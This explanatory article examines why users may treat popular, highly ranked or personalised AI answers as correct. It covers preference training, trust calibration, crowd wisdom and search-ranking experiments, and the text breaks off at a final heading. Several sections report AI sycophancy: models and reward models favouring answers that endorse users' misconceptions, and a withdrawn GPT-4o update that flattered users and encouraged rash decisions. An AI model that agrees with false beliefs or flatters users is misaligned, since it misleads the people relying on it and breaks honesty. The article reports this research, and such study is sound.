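# How users come to treat popular or personalised AI answers as objectively correct

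## What can it mean for an assistant's answer to be right?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, which is trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing. Its makers then adjust the model, partly through preference training, which teaches it to give the kinds of answers people chose when comparing them. People ask these assistants about medicine, shopping, work and love. Some of the answers rest on published evidence, some on what large numbers of people have liked or bought, and some on information the assistant has about the user. Users can rarely tell which from the wording, so they can take a popular answer, or one that suits them personally, to be objectively correct. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "correct" means for the question.

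Suppose a woman asks an assistant how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) an adult can take in a day, which laptop is best for her, and whether she should leave her job. The assistant answers that the maximum is 4,000 milligrams, that a certain 14-inch laptop is best, and that leaving is the right move. All three answers are short, fluent and free of doubt, so their tone alone gives her no reason to believe one more than another.

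### Three kinds of question

The dose is a factual question with one right answer, which she can look up. On its consumer page *Acetaminophen*, the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives a maximum of 4,000 milligrams in 24 hours for everyone aged 12 or over and advises never exceeding the dose on the label. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of how language models treat different askers, starts from the premise that whether an answer to a purely objective question is correct should not depend on the asker's identity, tastes, expertise or beliefs. A nurse and a plumber who ask for the general maximum should get the same number.

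The laptop question is person-dependent. Some answers are better than others, but which ones are better depends on what she does with the machine, how much weight she will carry and what she can pay. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) treats a request for the "best" of something, with no criteria attached, as a request for a subjective judgement. By that rule, "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is subjective, while a question about the battery capacity of an iPhone 13 is objective. But once she adds that she edits video, flies twice a month and has $1,200, much of the laptop question becomes a matter of facts that can be checked.

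Whether to leave the job is a value question. It depends partly on facts the assistant can get wrong, such as her savings and the state of hiring in her field. But two people with the same savings and prospects could reasonably choose differently, because one prizes security and the other cannot face another year of the work. When she asks the assistant to decide for her, she is making a verdict request. OpenAI (2025), the company behind ChatGPT, covers a similar question in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the example, a user who has lost interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. The recommended reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", and OpenAI marks a plain yes as a violation. Not every value question is a matter of taste, however, and in the same document OpenAI instructs the assistant to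 state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) uses a four-level scale running from purely objective to purely subjective conversations. "Should I change careers?" is at the subjective end, where there are no correct answers. "What's the best way to scale our database?" is one level closer to the objective end, since the answer depends on the company's needs but engineering principles still constrain it. "Do I need a visa for Japan?" is at the objective end, although the answer varies with the traveller's citizenship. This placement makes sense because a known rule determines the answer, and anyone with the same passport gets the same result.

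A similar problem arises with the dose. A Government of Canada (2016) leaflet gives the same 4,000-milligram maximum for adults, but adds that the safe amount may be lower for people who have liver disease or take three or more alcoholic drinks every day. So "What is the maximum dose?" and "How much can I take?" are different questions, and a user can easily type the first when they mean the second, or the reverse.

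### What an answer rests on

The basis of an answer is whatever it rests on, which may be evidence, other people's choices, the user's own details, or a mixture. The answer "The best option is the 14-inch model" could rest on evidence, such as laboratory measurements of battery life and records of how often each machine needs repair. It could be a popularity-ranked answer, which comes first because many people chose or approved it. Or it could be a personalised answer, which the assistant has changed because of something it knows or infers about the user, perhaps because she mentioned editing video last month. The basis could also be a mixture, as when the assistant drops every machine above her budget and then recommends whichever of the rest has the most five-star reviews.

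In each case the sentence is the same, and it leaves out whom the laptop is best for and by what measure. One way to find the basis for the recommendation would be to ask what would change it. If a new battery test would overturn it, it rests partly on evidence. If a rival's surge in sales would overturn it, it rests partly on other people's choices. If her neighbour would get a different recommendation by typing the same words from his own account, her details probably matter. She can't normally run these tests, and sees only a single answer.

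Even if she knew what the answer was based on, she would not yet know whether it was true. A popular answer can be true, as when most people say that the Earth goes round the Sun, so rejecting an answer because it is popular is no more sensible than accepting it for that reason. An answer that rests on evidence can also be false, because the study was poor or the label has changed since.

The basis does affect whether an answer is still correct for someone else. Say the woman has liver disease and the assistant, knowing this, tells her that 4,000 milligrams a day may be too much. That is correct for her. If she then tells her healthy brother that "4,000 is over the limit", that is false for him. It is more dangerous if he looks up the general maximum, gets the right number and passes it on to her, because that dose may be too much for her.

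OpenAI has a modest remedy for subjective questions: the assistant can state its interpretation and assumptions. "Best for video editing under $1,200, going mostly by customer reviews" is clumsier than "the best option", but the user can see what to object to. She may not care what the reviewers thought, or she may no longer edit video.

### When the answer follows the user's opinion

A personalised answer changes with the user's circumstances, whereas sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the facts do not warrant it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older sense of the word assumes a person who flatters insincerely for gain. Applied to a language model, the word describes a pattern in the answers and implies no motive. A popular definition among researchers, which *The Social Sycophancy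 Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to favour responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

A right answer is easy to define for factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a model agreeing with a user's false claim. It applies the label only where the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer is simply mistaken. Agreeing with a true claim counts as genuine agreement. OpenAI has a matching rule for its own models, which is that on objective questions, the facts in the reply should not vary with how the user phrases the question. For example, a user who writes that 6,000 milligrams of acetaminophen a day is surely fine should get the same 4,000-milligram limit as everyone else, unless she has a relevant condition such as liver disease.

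This definition has nothing to grip when no *y\** exists, as with the job. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a broader test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The user gives a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a view of themselves.
- The reply moves towards that cue, openly or by proceeding as if it were true.
- The move makes the reply worse as a piece of reasoning, for instance because it leaves a shaky premise unexamined or drops a relevant alternative.

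Suppose the woman writes that she should quit because her manager is jealous of her. Sympathy about a bad week passes the test, since warmth alone doesn't make a reply less accurate. A reply fails if it builds a resignation plan on the manager's jealousy without asking what the manager did or whether anything else could explain it, even if every sentence about notice periods is true. OpenAI has since given such cases more attention. An entry for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* lists a revision of the Model Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The drawback of the broader test is that somebody has to judge whether the reply should have included a question or a caveat, and reasonable judges will sometimes disagree.

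### Trusting an answer and acting on it

Trust is a person's belief that an answer or an assistant is accurate and dependable. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the person says they trust it. The distinction comes from research on automation, where Lee and See defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies it to health questions that people ask language models. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that happens case by case. They also note that a person may trust a system little and still have to rely on it.

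A man may tell a friend that he would give his chatbot three out of ten for trustworthiness. That night he has a headache, he has thrown away the tablet packet, and he doesn't want to wake anyone, so he asks the chatbot how many tablets he can take and takes that many. On a questionnaire he would look like a sceptic, yet he has relied on the chatbot completely. A pharmacist, by contrast, may think highly of the assistant but never act on its doses, because she keeps a reference book on the shelf. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* notes that sensible reliance depends not only on trust in the system but also on people's confidence in their own judgement, the task and the available alternatives.

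Trust is calibrated when it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) places calibrated trust between overtrust, which exceeds the system's reliability, and undertrust, which falls short of it. If an assistant is right nine times in ten and a user puts 90 percent confidence in every reply, her trust matches its average accuracy, but she will accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on AI systems that explain their outputs, therefore emphasises whether people recognise when a system is unreliable and adjust what they do.

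A stricter condition comes from *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), which counts trust in an automated system as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. This excludes trust that is right only by luck. Suppose the dose appears beside an approval count, the number of users who found the answer helpful, and the woman believes the dose because the count is 900. The dose happens to be correct, but her trust came from the count, and she will trust the next answer with a large count just as easily. The count would be a decent guide only if approval tracked accuracy.

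### Two ways to go wrong

Researchers call it over-reliance when a user accepts a wrong answer and under-reliance when a user rejects a right one. To see either error clearly, researchers need to know what the user would have thought alone, so in most of the research that Raees and Papangelis review, people make a judgement, see the AI's advice and then judge again. The informative cases are those where either the first judgement or the advice is right, but not both.

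| User's first judgement | Assistant's answer | User's final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepts a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejects a right answer (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejects a wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepts a wrong answer (over-reliance) |

These rows give two measures, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's advice when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A man who switches in eight of ten cases of the first kind and holds firm in three of ten of the second scores 0.8 and 0.3. Someone who copies every answer scores 1 and 0. The copier will do well with a very accurate assistant, but Raees and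 Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because the copier is merely complying and cannot tell good advice from bad.

A warning that makes people doubt every reply will stop some of them from accepting wrong answers but lead others to reject right ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* also raises the possibility that lower trust leads people to avoid the system altogether. When the question is about a drug, rejecting a right answer is no safer than accepting a wrong one, because a person who rejects the correct maximum dose may take 6,000 milligrams on a friend's advice.

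Both errors also require an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. She can do this with the answer about the dose. She can do it less strictly with the laptop recommendation, because the laptop either suits her or doesn't, though she may need a month to find out. In the reply about her job, she can check the statements about savings and hiring, but not the verdict itself. If she reads "leaving is the right move" as the same kind of finding as "4,000 milligrams", she makes a mistake that neither measure would detect.

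## How do other people's choices shape an answer, and when are they evidence of truth?

An answer can be popular in four senses. Raters may have preferred answers like it when comparing examples for training. Users may have given similar answers a thumbs-up. The same claim may appear on many web pages. Or the system may have generated several answers to the same question and kept the most common one. If the woman with the laptop question hears that the 14-inch model is "the popular choice", the reason could be any of these, or it could be sales figures.

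### Where the votes enter

Developers' own documents show that paid raters' judgements, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and web text all feed into assistants, at different stages. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the technical document that accompanies a release) states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model since overtaken by Gemini 4, lists human-preference data among the training materials. OpenAI combines several signals when it trains ChatGPT, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among them whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

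Thumbs-up votes can also go into training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores conversations rated this way for up to five years and may train models on the feedback.

Repetition on the web affects the model earlier, when it first learns from text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public web pages among the sources of that text, so the model is more likely to pick up a claim that appears on thousands of pages than one that appears on three. OpenAI and Anthropic both remove duplicates from their training data, which deals with copied text but probably does little about a claim that a thousand sites each word differently.

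In the remaining sense, a "popular" answer is the one a model gives most often when asked the same question repeatedly. Its answers can vary because it picks its words with some randomness. A developer can ask a question forty times and keep the most common result, a technique called self-consistency. Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique and reported that it raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. But OpenAI's description of how ChatGPT writes has the model producing one word after another and includes no voting step, so users can't assume that an ordinary reply was chosen this way.

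ChatGPT and Claude write each reply afresh rather than choosing from stored answers ranked by users' votes. The companies say they use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for research, testing and training, so a rating given today can only affect a later version of the model. An assistant that searches the web or a shop can still pass on a ranking somebody else made, such as a bestseller list.

### How preference training works

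*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The developer first trains the language model on good sample answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them.

Next the model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate competitors from the results of their matches:

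P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A's score is higher by about 0.4, the chance is 60%, and if it is higher by about 1.4, the chance is 80%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance. The formula has no term for accuracy. A true answer gets a higher score only to the extent that raters picked it, or answers like it.

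In the last phase the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including strange text on which the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty has a weight, β, and the best possible solution has a simple form:

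new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

After training, the odds of answer A over answer B equal the original odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB) / β).

Suppose answer A recommends a light laptop and answer B a cheaper, heavier one. The original model was equally likely to write either, and 60% of raters prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this 60:40 split into a score gap of ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the gap by ten, so the odds in favour of A become exp(4.05), or about 57.7 to 1. The model now recommends the light laptop about 98% of the time.

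Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that, in general, this kind of training raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80:20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. A weight of 1 would leave the 60:40 split unchanged. With no penalty, only the majority's answer would remain (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, 2024).

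The result also depends on the original model. If it had written B nine times as often as A, the same 60:40 preference would
raise A to about 87% instead of 98%. These figures are idealised. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training only approximates the best solution, so we shouldn't expect exactly 98:2 in a finished product.

Whether the sharpening is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues give the case of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model shouldn't assert in half its answers. Slocum and colleagues make a similar allowance for noise. Raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, much of it apparently through random error, and leaning towards the majority then cancels out errors, as a vote would. But the 40 raters who preferred the cheap laptop hadn't made a mistake. They may have had less money,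 or a desk they rarely leave. A user who sees only the light laptop can't tell from the answer that so many people would have chosen the other one.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and one that preserves variety. With the variety weight at 1, and leaving aside the original model's own leanings, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. In their tests, the method worked best between that setting and ordinary training, because too much variety lowered quality.

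### Do raters reward agreement?

Raters can also favour an answer because it agrees with the person asking. The best-known early evidence is from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

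In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a user's misconception and two replies, one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong, and one that persuasively endorsed it. The researchers had selected the endorsement from 4,096 attempts. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Vanity is a poor explanation for their choosing the endorsement, because they hadn't written the prompts and weren't judging replies to their own beliefs. They also had no internet access, and on the harder items some of them probably couldn't tell which reply was true.

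The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 did worse on the same material. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the persuasive endorsement above a correction without an explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

Later work narrows the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated sycophancy from warranted agreement. It used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets went along with the user, and whether the user's claim warranted agreement. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public compare answers from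 different models) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often graded equally agreeable.

Excluding ties, raters in the Anthropic data preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60:40 split in the laptop example, but the same formula shouldn't be used here because the more agreeable answers were often better in other ways too. For instance, when the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap in that dataset was 14.5 points, and raters were presumably rewarding a correct answer.

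That explanation doesn't cover everything. When users made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the agreeable answer, the largest that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list. In Community Alignment, the gap was 2.3 points against the agreeable answer. Whether people prefer flattery seems to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

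Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases a model's bias towards agreeing with users. When a user holds a false belief, training increases agreement if the original model's high-scoring answers are more likely to agree with the belief than to correct it. If the original model almost never agrees with the belief, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

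To see how often the condition holds, the researchers took factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the number of attempts grew, picking the top-scoring reply produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others, so it favoured the correct answer on most prompts.

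Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using feedback from sources other than human raters, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can reintroduce the raters' bias towards agreement. They identified values likely to make an automated judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 training steps, instructions that emphasised them led to inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often.

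Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to reward a reply that shares it. With a thumbs-up button, the user who wrote the prompt rates the answer.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

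The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not separate the effects of these changes, so the episode doesn't prove that the votes caused the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

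Some expert testers had said before the release that the updated model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The user trial relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so approval was part of both the training target and the review. A model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a later experiment in which participants were less satisfied with the version of an assistant that best resisted pressure to change its answers on a separate accuracy test. After the update, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch because of it, even when users' reactions look good.

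### When a majority is evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that 101 people independently judge whether a claim is true, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that most of them are right is about 98%, because their mistakes largely cancel out and their slight tendency to be right adds up. With more judges, that chance approaches 100%.

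By the same arithmetic, if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. A crowd is therefore least trustworthy on questions where a mistaken belief is more common than the correct one.

The training example also produced 98%, but only by coincidence, because that figure came from the penalty weight. Five raters who split 3 to 2 would give the same 98:2 as five million who split 3 million to 2 million, although by Condorcet's reasoning the second split is far stronger evidence of the truth if the raters are competent and independent. So how firmly an assistant favours an answer doesn't indicate how many people supported it or how much they knew.

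The theorem also assumes that the judges are all answering the question at issue, but raters usually answer a different one. A rater asked which of two replies is better may weigh clarity, tone and length as well as accuracy. If the replies give different maximum doses of acetaminophen, a rater who checks the packet will do far better than 60%, while one who picks the reply that sounds more professional might do no better than chance. A user who presses thumbs-up is often even less able to judge accuracy, because she asked the question to find out the answer.

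Repeated sampling is unusual in meeting the independence condition almost exactly, because each attempt is a fresh draw from the same model. But the chance of being right may be high for one question and low for the next. If the model gives a particular dose in 60% of its attempts, a vote among 101 attempts will nearly always produce that dose, whether it is right or wrong. Voting therefore removes the model's random errors but leaves its consistent ones, which then appear to have wide support.

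### What copying does to a crowd

Independence is the condition that web pages most obviously fail, because their writers read one another. If the 101 judges belong to five camps of about twenty, and everyone in a camp repeats its leader's opinion, there are effectively only five judges, and the chance of a correct majority drops from 98% to 68%.

Copying can do similar damage even when everyone is being sensible. If the judges vote in turn, seeing all earlier votes, and the first two say "true", the third has reason to say "true" even if she privately disagrees, because two opinions outweigh one. The same applies to every later judge, so their votes add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade. If each judge is right 60% of the time and follows her own opinion when the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the correct answer only about 69% of the time, however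 many people join it.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) observed a similar effect with music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, they let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. If the songs' appeal alone had determined their popularity, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every world.

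The songs' rankings differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th among the people who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, the most popular songs pulled further ahead.

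In a follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the real popularity ranking partway through and showed participants the false one. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered. Since no song is objectively correct, these experiments can't show a crowd missing the truth, but they do show that a download count can be a poor record even of what people would have liked on their own.

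In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the same idea on a working news site. Over five months, they randomly selected some of 101,281 comments and gave each a single up-vote as soon as it appeared. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untouched comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Because the comments were selected at random, their quality can't explain the difference.

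A false down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. Readers of such a site therefore have more reason to doubt a high score than a low one. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found this herding in topics such as politics and business, but not in general news.

A person who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT doesn't see how others voted, so those votes aren't affected by this kind of herding. But many people can still vote for the same wrong answer if they all like its confident tone. One source of popularity can also add to another. Slocum and colleagues note that language models already write a significant portion of online content. An answer that training has pushed from 60% to 98% can end up on thousands of web pages, where it will look like the view of thousands of writers, both to readers and in the next model's training data.

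### Finding the minority that knows

Sometimes a crowd's responses can reveal the right answer even when most of its members are wrong. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduces a method for finding it. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

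One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose that 65% say yes and 35% say no. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no usually know about Harrisburg, but they also predict a large majority for yes because they know others will make the mistake. If the average prediction is 78% for yes and 22% for no, the method picks "no" because its actual share, 35%, is higher than predicted.

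The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which can be the majority's answer. Asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people correctly say yes. Those who say no have no special knowledge of what others believe and tend to expect others to agree with them, so "yes" is more popular than predicted and the method selects it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

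The method needs a minority who know the answer and understand why others get it wrong. It can't tell the woman whether to leave her job, because a surprisingly large vote for leaving would reflect something about the voters rather than a fact they had spotted. It also needs the second question, which asks what people expect everyone else to say. A thumbs-up or a rater's choice between two answers records only what that person preferred.

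## Do people take a high rank or wide approval as a sign of correctness?

Users usually learn of other people's choices through an answer's position in a list or a figure beside it. They have to work out what it implies about accuracy that a result comes first, or that 90% of users reportedly found an answer helpful. Researchers have studied the effect of position for two decades, mostly with search engines. Experiments on approval counts beside AI answers are much newer and rarer.

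### Reordering Google's results

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave college students ten search tasks and recorded their eye movements as they used Google. One group saw the results in Google's own order, a second saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten reversed. The students favoured links near the top even when their summaries were less relevant to the task. Students with a degraded ranking examined the page more closely but still succeeded less often.

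The samples in this research were very small. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recruited 22 students for an experiment with the same three orders and got usable eye-tracking data from 16, or five or six per group. All five authors also worked on the 2007 paper, and both papers probably describe the same students, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

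Software between the students' computers and Google changed the order, and none of the students suspected it. Outside judges rated how relevant each summary was. Joachims and colleagues compared these ratings with the clicks on the top two links, which students tend to look at about equally often. The table adds together their normal and swapped groups and leaves out cases where a student clicked both links or neither.

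| Judges' rating | Clicked only the first link | Clicked only the second link |
|---|---|---|
| First link more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second link more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance mattered, since the second link did much better when the judges rated it more relevant. But the first link got 20 of the 24 clicks when the judges saw no difference, and most of the clicks even when it was less relevant. Joachims and colleagues used the term "trust bias" for people's tendency to click a link partly because the search engine has placed it high.

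People may also click the first link for reasons other than trust in Google's ranking. In an earlier round with 29 students and the unaltered ranking, those who clicked the first link had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. The rest of the time, they may have clicked the first result that looked good enough, which requires no belief about how well Google ranks pages.

The effect of rank also depends on the type of question. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) varied the position of the result that people needed. People found it less often when it was low on the page, especially when they were looking for a piece of information rather than a particular website. People can recognise a restaurant's homepage in a list of results, but they often can't tell from the summaries which page has a fact right. When looking for information,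 they tried the top results even when they considered them less relevant. Position therefore had more influence when people were less able to check, as is usually the case when a user asks an assistant about a drug dose.

A 2018 repetition by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, tested 25 students in Germany with the same three orders and found weaker trust. Google's best result got about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when it came second and about 50% when it came last. Position still affected clicks, but relevance affected them far more. Where the students looked depended more on position.

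This study is not enough to conclude that people had become more critical of Google, because most of the students were taking library and information courses and may have had lessons in web searching. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but students may rate a result higher because they have just clicked it, which would make relevance look more important to their choices than it was.

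A biased ranking can change people's opinions as well as which results they click. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), participants searched for information on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number who held the view their results favoured rose from 135 before the search to 159 after it. Some of that shift may have come from the arguments on the pages they opened, rather than from a belief that high-ranked pages are right.

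### When following the ranking makes sense

Clicking the first link can be sensible even when its summary looks worse. Suppose a search engine puts the better of two pages first 80% of the time, and a user who judges by the summaries picks the better one 65% of the time. If her own impression favours the second page, and her mistakes are unrelated to the search engine's, the odds that the first page is better are:

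(0.80 / 0.20) ÷ (0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 2.15 to 1

The chance is about 68%, so she should go with the ranking. If the ranking were right only 60% of the time, the chance would fall to about 45%, and she should follow her own impression instead.

By this reasoning, the students weren't foolish to trust Google's order. The researchers had made a normally reliable ranking less reliable without telling them, and the students had no way to tell.

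Relying on rank misleads people when the order reflects something other than quality, such as an advertiser's payment or popularity. Schultheiß and colleagues note that search engines estimate credibility largely from popularity and use clicks to adjust their rankings. The clicks a page gets because it is ranked first can then keep it there.

Joachims and colleagues therefore advised against treating every click as an endorsement. They proposed counting only clicks that go against the ranking. If a user skips the second link and clicks the third, for instance, that suggests the third is better than the second. With Google's unaltered rankings, these comparisons agreed with the judges' ratings about 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

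When a list shows approval counts and also puts the most popular option first, people may be responding to the count, the position or both. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that humans choosing from randomly ordered lists favoured the early positions more strongly than AI agents did. If people also do this when popularity sets the order, some of what looks like deference to the crowd is a habit of choosing from the top. That habit may also partly explain why, in the music experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, the hits pulled further ahead once the songs appeared in order of downloads.

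### Approval counts drawn at random

To isolate the effect of a count, researchers have to change it without changing the answer or its position. Li and Aral (2025) did this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment run in spring 2024 with 4,927 US adults who were broadly representative in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant saw answers to nine search queries. Five were policy disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The others concerned inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harms of climate change.

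The answers were real ones from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Every participant read the same wording, and only the presentation differed between the six groups:

- the AI answer alone
- the same text in the format of an ordinary Google result, with a statement that AI had not written it
- the AI answer with links to sources
- the AI answer with coloured highlighting to show which statements were well supported
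- the AI answer after a short explanation of how AI search works
- the AI answer with an approval count

After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

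The approval count was a sentence at the end of the answer claiming that a certain percentage of users had found such information helpful. The percentage was a random number, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35, and no real users had voted. Even if the figure had been real, it would have been poor evidence that the answer was correct, because it referred to AI-generated information on the topic in general rather than to the answer on the screen, and it didn't include the number of voters.

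The counts still affected trust. Each participant in this group saw high counts with some answers and low counts with others. Trust was 0.213 points lower with a low count than with a high one, and willingness to share was 0.286 points lower. These effects are small. The difference in trust is what you would get if about one person in five lowered their rating by one point. But the counts were random, so they could not help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

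Two of the nine answers contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes. The vaccine answer recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, although the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Participants trusted both of these answers, and five of the other seven, significantly less when the count was low, so those who saw a high count were more inclined to believe the mistake about vaccines.

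### Does a high count beat no count?

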